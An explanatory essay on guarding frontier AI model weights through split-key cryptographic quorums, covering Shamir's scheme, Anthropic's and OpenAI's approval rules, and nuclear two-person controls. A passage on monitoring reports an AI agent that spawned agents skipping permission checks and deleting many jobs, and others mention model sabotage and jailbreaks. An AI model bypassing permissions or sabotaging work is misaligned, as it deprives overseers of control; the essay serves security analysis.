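# Institutional checks on frontier model access and cryptographic quorums

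## What are model weights, and what does a cryptographic quorum do?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run or retrain the model, so a company that wants to keep control of it has to control who can get the weights. One way is to set a rule that certain people must approve any access. The company can leave this rule on paper or have software check it. It can also build the rule into the encryption that protects the weights, by splitting the decryption key among several people so that only certain groups of them can put it back together. Cryptographers call this secret sharing, and each person's piece a share. A group that can satisfy the rule by acting together is a quorum.

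The mathematics of secret sharing is old and sound, but it is less clear whether secret sharing preserves the check the rule was meant to provide. The people who hold the key shares may collude or be coerced, an executive may bypass them, and the key controls only some of what happens to a model.

### From a large file to a short key

A model starts as an architecture, which is an arrangement of calculations. Training on a very large body of data adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the outputs are useful. These numbers are the model's weights, and they are stored as a file. The research organisation RAND (2024) reported that the files for some frontier models (the most capable of their time) already took up a terabyte or more. To produce equivalent weights from scratch, a rival would need the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power, and RAND cited training costs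 of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These prices are for an earlier generation of models, but weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one.

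A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. Filters on those computers can block dangerous questions or answers, monitors can look for patterns of misuse, and the developer can close accounts. A thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids all of these. The developer also trains the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. A stolen copy keeps this training because it is part of the weights, but the thief can try to train it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists simple modifications of a model among the ways researchers have got round safeguards, and notes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard a model whose weights are public. Much the same limits apply to a stolen copy, though in that case the developer never chose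 to accept the risk. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

If the company encrypts the file with a secret key and stores only the encrypted version, a thief must also steal the key to use the weights. RAND recommends encryption of at least 256-bit strength, and a 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, about thirty billion times smaller than a terabyte. Designers rely heavily on having so much less to keep secret. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a design for running encrypted models inside a protected area of a device's processor, assumes that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model, so confidentiality depends on the key. The design does not stop an attacker from disrupting the stored file, since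 encryption controls who can read the weights but does not prevent anyone from deleting them.

RAND considers the size of the weights a help to defenders, because unauthorised copying of terabytes is easier to monitor or prevent. Defenders lose this advantage when they rely on encryption, because a key is short enough to write on a slip of paper. Encryption also protects only the copies that the company encrypted, so if a less secure copy exists, a thief will take that one.

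### Splitting a key by hand

The company now has a short key to protect. Shamir (1979) starts from this problem in *How to Share a Secret*. Encrypting the key with another key leaves that second key to guard, so "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". If the company keeps the key in one place, a single breakdown or death can lose it for good, but keeping copies in several places gives a thief more targets.

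Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret.

A small example needs only mental arithmetic. Work modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so that every number lies between 0 and 10. Let the secret be 7. The dealer, the person or machine that makes the shares, picks a slope at random, say 3, and gets the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

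- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

Suppose holders 1 and 2 meet. The value goes from 10 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 2, so the slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. If holders 1 and 3 meet instead, the value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 7. Holders 2 and 3 find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11.

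Now suppose holder 1 is alone with the share 10. For any secret that this holder might guess, some line runs through both the guess and the share:

| Guessed secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits share 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each guess at the secret goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of the eleven slopes, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely and the holder has learned nothing about the secret from the share. But if the dealer excluded a slope of 0, holder 1 could rule out 10 as the secret. If the modulus were 10, which is not prime, holder 2 could work out that the secret is odd.

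The general version is a (k, n) threshold scheme, in which any k of n holders can rebuild the secret and k − 1 of them learn nothing. It replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which k points determine. If three holders are required, the curve is a parabola. The prime is very large for real keys, but each share is still only about as long as the key. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for robustness, and two-of-three fits that formula. If a company loses one share and a thief reads one of the other two, the company can still rebuild its key, but the thief can't.

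Shamir's proof covers only the shares, not the strength of the encryption. If a file were scrambled with the toy key, an attacker who had the file could try all eleven possible keys. A 256-bit key prevents this in practice because it has about 10^77 possible values.

The other limit is that old shares still work together after new ones are issued. Shamir pointed out that a dealer can issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new line through it, for instance 7 + 5x, which gives 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combines holder 1's old share (10) with holder 2's new one (6) gets 3, which is wrong, but two old shares still produce 7. Reissuing therefore protects the company only if enough holders destroy their old shares.

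### Who counts as a quorum

A plain threshold treats all share holders alike, but a company's rule usually depends on who they are. Suppose Ana, a security officer, and Ben and Chloe, both executives, each hold a share. Share holders with the same role form a compartment, so Ana makes up the security compartment, and Ben and Chloe make up the executive compartment. The company's rule requires the security officer plus either executive.

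Three groups can then rebuild the key: Ana with Ben, Ana with Chloe, and all three together. These are the authorised groups, and the full list of them is the access structure. Ana and Ben form a minimal authorised group, because neither can be left out. The group of three is authorised but not minimal, because either Ben or Chloe could be left out. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) is the source of these definitions, and it sensibly puts choosing the access structure before finding a scheme that realises it.

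A blocking group is a group that can stop the others from rebuilding the key by withholding its shares. Ana is a blocking group by herself. Ben is not, because Ana can use Chloe's share instead, but Ben and Chloe together are. Under a plain two-of-three threshold, it would take any two of them to block. Under either scheme, Ana and Ben can rebuild the key even if Chloe objects.

*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) turns such a rule into shares by writing it as a formula made of "and" and "or". For "and", the method splits the secret into random numbers that add up to it. For "or", it gives each alternative person the same number. With the secret 7, again modulo 11, Ana might get 4 while Ben and Chloe each get 3. Ana and either executive can add their numbers to recover the secret. Ben and Chloe together have only the number 3, so they learn nothing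 about the secret. Where a rule requires "any two executives", one of Shamir's threshold schemes fills that place in the formula. Benaloh and Leichter proved that the method works for every rule under which an authorised group stays authorised when people are added, although some rules need impractically many shares. They also proved that a threshold scheme alone cannot express some rules, such as "A with B, or C with D", even if some people hold more shares than others.

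### Paper, software and split keys

Suppose Ben wants the weights and Ana has not agreed. What stops him depends on where the company has put its rule.

If the rule exists only in a written policy, nothing technical stops someone whose account can open the files from breaking it. The company has to trust everyone with that access to obey the policy, and trust somebody to notice and act when they don't.

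Approval software is an improvement because Ben can no longer take the key on his own. The system holds the key, or can fetch it, and releases it only after recording approval from both Ana and an executive. But the key still exists in one piece, and an administrator can change the software that checks for approvals. The company now has to trust whoever runs the approval system, whoever can edit its code, and whoever manages the accounts that identify Ana. The third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand insiders and criminal syndicates, requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files, or a bug. These measures make the software harder to subvert, but anyone who succeeds still gets the key without Ana's approval.

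Encryption alone does not create a cryptographic quorum. A separate RAND list of controls has one entry for encrypting weights in storage and in transit and another for restricting access by role. A company can do both while leaving the whole key with the software that checks the roles. It can also tie the key to one person's password, which protects the weights cryptographically but does not require a quorum.

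Cryptographic enforcement is a substantial gain because splitting the key leaves no complete key for the administrator to release. Deleting the approval check or taking over the server would not open the file, because Ben still could not reconstruct the key without Ana's share.

A cryptographic quorum changes what the company must trust. It must trust that no unauthorised group can assemble enough shares, that the dealer who split the key kept no copy, and that the machine on which the quorum rebuilds the key is secure. Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company whose executives sign cheques jointly. Each carries a magnetic card with a share, and a device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the signing key and later destroys it. He observed that the device holds no secrets between uses, so nobody need guard it against inspection. It must still be protected against tampering, because someone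 who alters it to keep the key needs only one legitimate approval to make further approvals unnecessary. Work on trustworthy machines for handling weights is unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the field's most important tasks. It ranked hardware-based protection for weights and other sensitive components during use fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for weights eighth.

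Recovery arrangements need the same scrutiny. A company that fears losing its key will be tempted to keep a spare, and the people who can reach it become an authorised group that the written rule doesn't list. RAND's highest security level, which RAND considered unattainable in 2024, forbids any other way to decrypt the data, so losing the key means losing the data. A company that wants the full security of a split key has to accept that risk, at least for the copies the key protects.

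Two rules serve as test cases from here on. The base rule requires one security officer and two executives. The safety-team rule also requires a member of the safety team, the staff who assess a model's dangers. In Benaloh and Leichter's terms, the base rule splits the key into a security part and an executive part that any two executives can rebuild, and the safety-team rule adds one more number to the sum. Requiring this fourth signature gives the safety team a power it lacks under the base rule: it can block access if all its members refuse, because no number of officers and executives can replace them. One dissenting member of a larger team cannot block access alone, because any colleague's share is enough.

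## Who must approve access to weights and release decisions at AI companies today?

The base rule, which requires a security officer and two executives, is stricter than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published about access to weights. Both companies also have rules about whether to develop or release a model, which are easy to confuse with rules about access. An engineer who needs to copy a model's weights to a new group of machines may need a colleague's approval, but neither of them is deciding whether the public can use the model. When a chief executive approves a release, customers can usually send requests to machines that hold the weights, and the chief executive never needs to access the weights.

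A split key can enforce an access rule fairly directly, because a person can't read the encrypted weights without it. It is harder to see how a split key would enforce a release decision, since the company will often have decrypted the weights for testing before anyone decides whether to release the model.

### Approving an employee's access

Anthropic called for multi-party authorisation in a July 2023 post on the security of frontier models. In October 2024 it published plans, which it called non-binding, to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would instead request temporary access with the fewest permissions the task needed. Each request would require a prompt on a hardware authentication device, a stated reason and another employee's approval. The plans also included research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights,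 which should reduce the number of people who need to request it.

By May 2025, Anthropic required a second party to authorise employees' requests for access to model weights. This requirement formed part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key and writes a justification, and the second party must authorise the request at the time. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to make an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It also leaves security staff with less to monitor and gives someone else a chance to review the request.

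Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed two-party approval among ten notable security measures, meaning that a second employee must approve access to weights and other sensitive resources. Anthropic redacted part of that entry for public safety. Two-party approval was still on the list in August, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without showing which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions. Some of the company's controls had exceptions in 2025, when Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as remaining work.

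None of these descriptions identifies the second person by role. If any colleague with the right permission can approve access, two engineers on the same team can open the weights. A safety researcher who objected couldn't stop them, because the engineer who wanted access could ask someone else. Anthropic's actual rule may be narrower, and the company has a good reason not to publish a list of approvers, since attackers could target them. But the published rule does not give the security staff or the safety team the role that the two test rules give them.

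OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and it lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of access controls. It does not specify how many people must approve access or who they are. For staff who reach the weights through an internal interface, it describes authorisation, rate limits and monitoring but does not mention a second approver.

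Neither company describes splitting a decryption key among its staff in these documents, and there is no well-known public example from any other developer. Anthropic's system automates an approval requirement, so it is approval software unless the redacted passages describe something stronger. OpenAI mentions both encryption and multi-party approval but does not say who can access the whole key.

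Anthropic puts checks on the people who could change its approval software. It requires extra reviewers for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and it assigns critical parts of those repositories to designated teams. Engineers must also sign their changes cryptographically, which shows who made each one but is unrelated to the key to the weights. Claude helps review routine changes. An administrator who wanted to weaken the two-party check might therefore have to get past another approval rule, though software enforces that rule too.

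### Which insiders the protections leave out

Anthropic classifies insiders by access, not skill. In 2025, it defined a basic insider as someone with neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the sales department would therefore count as basic. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only basic insiders.

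Two-party control was built for employees who can request temporary access, but Anthropic does not commit to defending against any of them. An engineer acting alone must still find an approver, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would stop that engineer, let alone one with a willing colleague.

Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic then extended it to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the reasons in its changelog. One concern behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely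 to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights, too few to affect the risk much. The other concern was models that can do AI research, where Anthropic mainly feared that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

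The small number of employees is not very reassuring, because any one of them could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on such a leak being unlikely, and the changelog contains no estimate of how likely it is.

Observers also disagreed in 2025 about how many people the exclusion covers. Critics pointed out that someone at a cloud provider may have access to systems that process the weights but no authority to use the weights themselves. Anthropic's definition, read literally, makes that person a sophisticated insider. One critic thought this left hundreds of people with the opportunity and motive to get the weights, including some outside Anthropic whose interests opposed its own. Others took the definition to cover only people with authorised access to the weights, which would be a much smaller group.

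The literal reading seems better. Anthropic could have settled the matter when it defined the term again in February 2026, but it kept the phrase about systems that process model weights. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic also offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the people who approve access on a partner's machines may not be Anthropic's employees. Anthropic does require outside partners to have equivalent security controls, including protections against insiders and approval for access to deployed models.

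Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has changed. In 2025 the company argued that it did not need protection against sophisticated insiders and nation states. In its February 2026 report, it acknowledged that it could not yet provide this protection, which would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer could yet withstand such attackers. Both explanations may be true, but the later one gives more reason to consider a tool such as a split key.

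When it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Much of its current plan is to monitor insiders more closely. In its safety roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. It would use AI to search these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

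ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the August report that shows why the company wants this. An employee whose use of AI went unlogged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed the deleted jobs but not the agents that were skipping checks. It has since added controls that it believes would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Better monitoring would help the company catch such behaviour sooner, but it would help less against theft, because the company cannot recall a stolen copy.

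### What outsiders ask for

RAND's third security level covers threats from insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can access model weights. RAND also recommended that companies reduce the number of people authorised to access weights and set up insider-threat programmes.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are stricter still, but they apply only to more capable systems, those that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a system should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to do much more catastrophic harm. The developer would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's fourth level, and an internal usage policy with controls or monitoring to stop staff, "up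 to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it.

These are recommendations for every frontier developer, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plan for such systems relies on monitoring, alignment assessments, ambitious security research and outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach this level as soon as early 2027, so there may be little time to close the gap.

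The law is less specific. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories' security must address insiders among other threats.

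OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both, so it gives some idea of what compliance looks like. To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors its systems for unusual activity. It also runs models in isolated sandboxes and restricts the data that can leave them. OpenAI mentions multi-party approval only as an example of an access control and does not present any particular set of approvers as legally required.

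### Deciding whether to develop or release a model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide which plans for development or deployment may go ahead. The officer is a member of staff in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from July 2026, Anthropic has experts draft a Risk Report on its models and collect criticism from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive and the officer, who also decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. Afterwards they share their decision with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors.

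The Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models look less risky given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. Anthropic expects to use it only if it considers the absolute level of industry-wide risk high. Wider approval therefore applies when the company might be most tempted to go ahead because its rivals are doing so. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two ordinary approvers, makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and may therefore decide whether the Board and the Trust get a vote.

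The policy also leaves unclear how the exception works between reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has a general duty to approve such decisions. The Board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report, but the policy does not specify whether they must also approve a release between reports that relies on the same argument. The Trust can demand an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers, but neither power lets it block a release.

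At OpenAI, one person decides whether to release a model. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and recommends whether to deploy it. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. Leadership can decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

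The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Board can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* refers back to these arrangements for the details of how the company governs deployment, and adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

The published rules look like this in the vocabulary of quorums:

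| Action | Who must agree | Who can block it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights at Anthropic | The employee who asks and a second employee | No single colleague, if several can approve |
| Ordinary risk decision at Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either one |
| Decision at Anthropic that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, Board and Trust | Any of the four |
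| Deployment at OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate | Only the person who decides |

OpenAI's Board is not in the last row because it can reverse a decision, but nobody has to ask it first. Reversal can work for a model on the company's own servers, which the company can withdraw, but not after the company has published the weights or given them to someone else. The holder of a share in a split key, by contrast, has to act before anyone can decrypt the file.

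The two-signature rule at Anthropic is the closest of these to a cryptographic quorum, and in principle each signatory could hold a share. But the company can rewrite the rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most revisions after the first were small and did not change the approvers, though one in April gave the Trust its powers over outside review. If a split key enforced the rule, any change to the list of approvers would also require issuing new shares and getting enough of the old ones destroyed.

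## Where does the two-person rule come from, and how has it worked?

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights. This is a two-person rule, which means that at least two authorised people must take part in an action. Banks have long used such rules for their vaults, and many companies require two signatures on a large cheque. The most elaborate version controls American nuclear weapons. Computer scientists later cited that version as a model, and its history includes most of the problems that a company with a split key would face.

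### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman is a long-range nuclear missile that the US Air Force has kept in underground silos since the early 1960s. Two officers in a buried launch control centre are responsible for ten missiles, and only the president can authorise a launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes what the officers at one South Dakota site, now a museum, would have done if ordered to launch.

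An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over the speakers. The officers compare its authentication code with one they already hold, and both must agree that the codes match. This protects against a forged order and against one officer misreading a real one.

They then open a small red safe that contains two launch keys. According to the National Park Service, each officer has a padlock on the safe, so neither can take both keys while the other is asleep or out of the room. Each officer puts a key into a switch on a separate console, and they turn the keys together. The switches are 12 feet apart, so an officer who had both keys still could not turn them alone.

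Two officers who agreed to launch without an order would get past all of these safeguards. The missiles therefore also need a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post. Crews also watch one another, and Air Force Magazine (1988) described how a crew miles away could stop a launch that nobody had ordered. Since 1977 the officers have also needed an unlock code that arrives with the order, so even several crews cannot launch on their own initiative unless they get the code some other way.

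The second vote also protects against coercion. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, launch officers carried sidearms and were allowed to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorised launch. An officer could also use the gun to threaten a colleague, but would find it much harder to threaten a crew in a different bunker.

The Air Force must also be able to launch when the president gives the order, and the crew's part takes less than five minutes. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that several control centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. An aircraft can launch the missiles even if an enemy has compromised every crew on the ground. In quorum terms, two crews with the code are an authorised group, but a single crew that refuses is not a blocking group. The safety-team rule, by contrast, gives a small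 team a veto. A nuclear deterrent could hardly work with such a veto, but most companies can leave their weights locked for a day without serious harm while people argue.

### What the second person is for

The U.S. Air Force applies its two-person rule to maintenance, storage and transport too. Its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Members must also be trained, certified as reliable and assigned to that particular task. If one starts to do something wrong, the other must step in immediately.

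The second person must understand the work, not just hold a second key. The guard who controls entry to a restricted area can't count as the second person for someone inside it, and two people with only interim certificates can't form a team. The Air Force treats it as a violation if a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering took place.

The Air Force does not let people join a team that could reach a weapon if they have access to "Sigma 14" information, the Energy Department's term for information about ways to set one off without authorisation. This separates knowledge of how to defeat the controls from physical access to the weapon. A company could similarly refuse key shares to the engineers who maintain the machine that rebuilds the key.

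The U.S. Air Force also has rules for when keeping two people on watch is impractical. During some maintenance work, one qualified person may monitor a door with two combination locks, provided that nobody knows both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team closes the door with a numbered seal and checks the number with someone off-site. The team receives its seals daily and may not store unused ones at the site, which makes it harder for anyone to break a seal and replace it unnoticed.

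Anthropic has not said what its second approver must know to judge a request. Even a knowledgeable approver may not look closely, since people sometimes check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too.

### From guards to codes

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, sometimes with very little American control over them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described two allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off within five minutes. One American serviceman was inside the fence with them, and one American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. The two Americans could not have stopped the allies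 from flying off with the weapons.

A second key did not necessarily improve security. Under some arrangements, the United States and the host country each held a key to a weapon, but a visiting congressman found the American key hanging on the wall of a control room. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official, cited this as evidence against relying on the "two key" theory. He favoured a lock on the weapon itself that would need a code or signal from elsewhere.

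The officials at the briefing also thought it feasible to require separate signals from NATO's commander in Europe, the United States and the host country. All three would have had to agree, making this a three-of-three access structure eighteen years before Shamir published his scheme.

That July, a State Department lawyer distinguished custody, which means physically guarding a weapon, from control, which means preventing its unauthorised use (*Atomic Stockpiles*, 1961). Such a lock would stop an ally from using a stolen bomb but not from stealing one, although it would probably remove the main reason for doing so. A mechanical lock would also do little to stop American commanders from firing too early. An electronic one might let the president control the final arming of each weapon, but it was still some years away.

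The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were reluctant. They assumed that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". The lawyer thought they were assuming what they needed to prove, and objected to letting the military decide how much safety to give up.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. These became known as permissive action links, or PALs. They spread slowly, and in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had none.

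The earliest permissive action links, the devices that lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, were three-digit combination locks. Later versions had four digits so that two people could each know half the code. This is a crude form of secret sharing, and it is weaker than Shamir's scheme because knowing two of the digits cuts the possible codes from 10,000 to 100. One share from Shamir's scheme would not have narrowed the search at all.

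PALs can use short codes because the weapon limits the number of guesses. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. An encrypted file can't limit guesses, because a thief can copy it and try keys on as many computers as they like. A 12-digit code, the longest that PALs have used, would therefore be far too short to protect a model's weights.

### The eight zeros

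Minuteman missiles in the United States had a lock in the launch system instead of the warhead. Before turning their keys, the officers had to "enable" the missiles from a panel with eight numbered thumbwheels. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Jacobson's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (2018). He said that the code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that when members of Congress asked about this, the military denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

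Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. A 1973 revision gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the thumbwheels, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else, so an officer just turned a switch. A 1978 revision adds a step for inserting an unlock code. Blair also quotes the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. The history describes removing the enable code from the control centres and installing a new panel that would work only after the crew received a code from outside.

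Blair's evidence is convincing that before 1977 crews did not need a secret code from their superiors. The denial might be defensible on a narrow reading, because if the thumbwheels always stood at zero, perhaps the zeros were not really a code. The popular version of the story adds that commanders chose zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch, but the manuals don't establish that motive.

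The reason for the change in 1977 is better documented. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers, and Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* puts the reduction at a third. To make the schedule bearable, the Air Force decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. According to Blair, officers had already been doing so for years, in violation of the two-person rule. A sleeping officer couldn't stop the other from acting alone, so the Air Force moved the code off-site. A company that splits its key might make the same trade by relaxing its review of requests because the encryption seems so strong.

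### A rule for crews, not for the president

The launch procedure tests whether an order came from the president, not whether the president should have given it. In late 1973, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from training. At his board of inquiry, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful, and Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being. The Air Force discharged him in 1975.

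The Air Force treated Hering harshly, but its position fits the rule's purpose, which is to prevent launches the president has not authorised. If each officer also judged the merits of an order, the president could not count on the missiles being launched, and an enemy might doubt that they ever would be.

The president needs no second person's approval to order a nuclear strike, and Jacobson noted that no Cabinet member could curb that authority. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2017), a senator from Maryland said voters at town hall meetings kept asking whether the president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause, and also wanted to protect presidents from pressure to retaliate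 in haste.

On paper, the base rule for weights is stricter with top leaders than the nuclear launch rule is, because they also need a security officer's share. In practice, much depends on how that officer understands the job. An officer who checks only that a request really came from the chief executive, as a launch officer does with an order from the president, leaves the chief executive as unconstrained as the president.

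### Screening the share holders

Besides using locks, the Air Force monitors the people who have access to nuclear weapons. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors and medical staff keep assessing whether these people are mentally and physically fit for the work, and the Air Force can remove anyone who is not. Wiese writes that the programme tries to exclude people who are more likely to launch without an order, as well as those who are less likely to turn their keys when they receive one.

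A company could copy the first aim, but copying the second would defeat the purpose of the safety-team rule. The safety team's share is useful only if its holder is willing to refuse a genuine request from a senior executive. If the company removes people who seem likely to refuse, the share no longer works as a check.

Screening also misses a lot. In 2014 investigators found 11 senior launch officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. They also discovered that 34 officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and 92 eventually lost their certification. The cheating is more worrying for a two-person rule than the drug use, because both members of a team could have been certified without being able to recognise a mistake.

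Several people can also fail at once for the same reason. In July 2008, three members of a launch crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while in possession of classified launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force decertified all three and sanctioned six more officers, including two squadron commanders. Adding a third person helps little if all three are tired or share a motive. Experiments on pairs also suggest that working together can itself encourage dishonesty.

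### From missile crews to system administrators

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) brought the idea of requiring two keys into computer security as "separation of privilege", one of its eight design principles. An organisation can give the two keys to different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust exposes the information. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

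Businesses had a related practice called separation of duties. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) gives the example of buying goods, where one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. A dishonest buyer can't easily get the company to pay for goods that never arrived, because someone else records deliveries. Clark and Wilson also proposed that anyone who can create or certify a procedure should not be able to run it on real data.

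Missile officers carry out the same act side by side, but these employees see different parts of a transaction, so the delivery clerk knows something the buyer does not. A rule that draws approvers from several compartments can have the same advantage. A security officer may know whether the destination machine is safe, while someone on the safety team knows whether the planned use is dangerous. Three executives, by contrast, might all be relying on the same briefing.

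The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes dual authorisation in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under this control, a system must block the commands or actions that an organisation selects until two authorised people approve them. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely, and advises caution in using the control where public safety might require an immediate response. The control is optional even in NIST's standard set for high-impact systems. Approval software can satisfy it without splitting keys.

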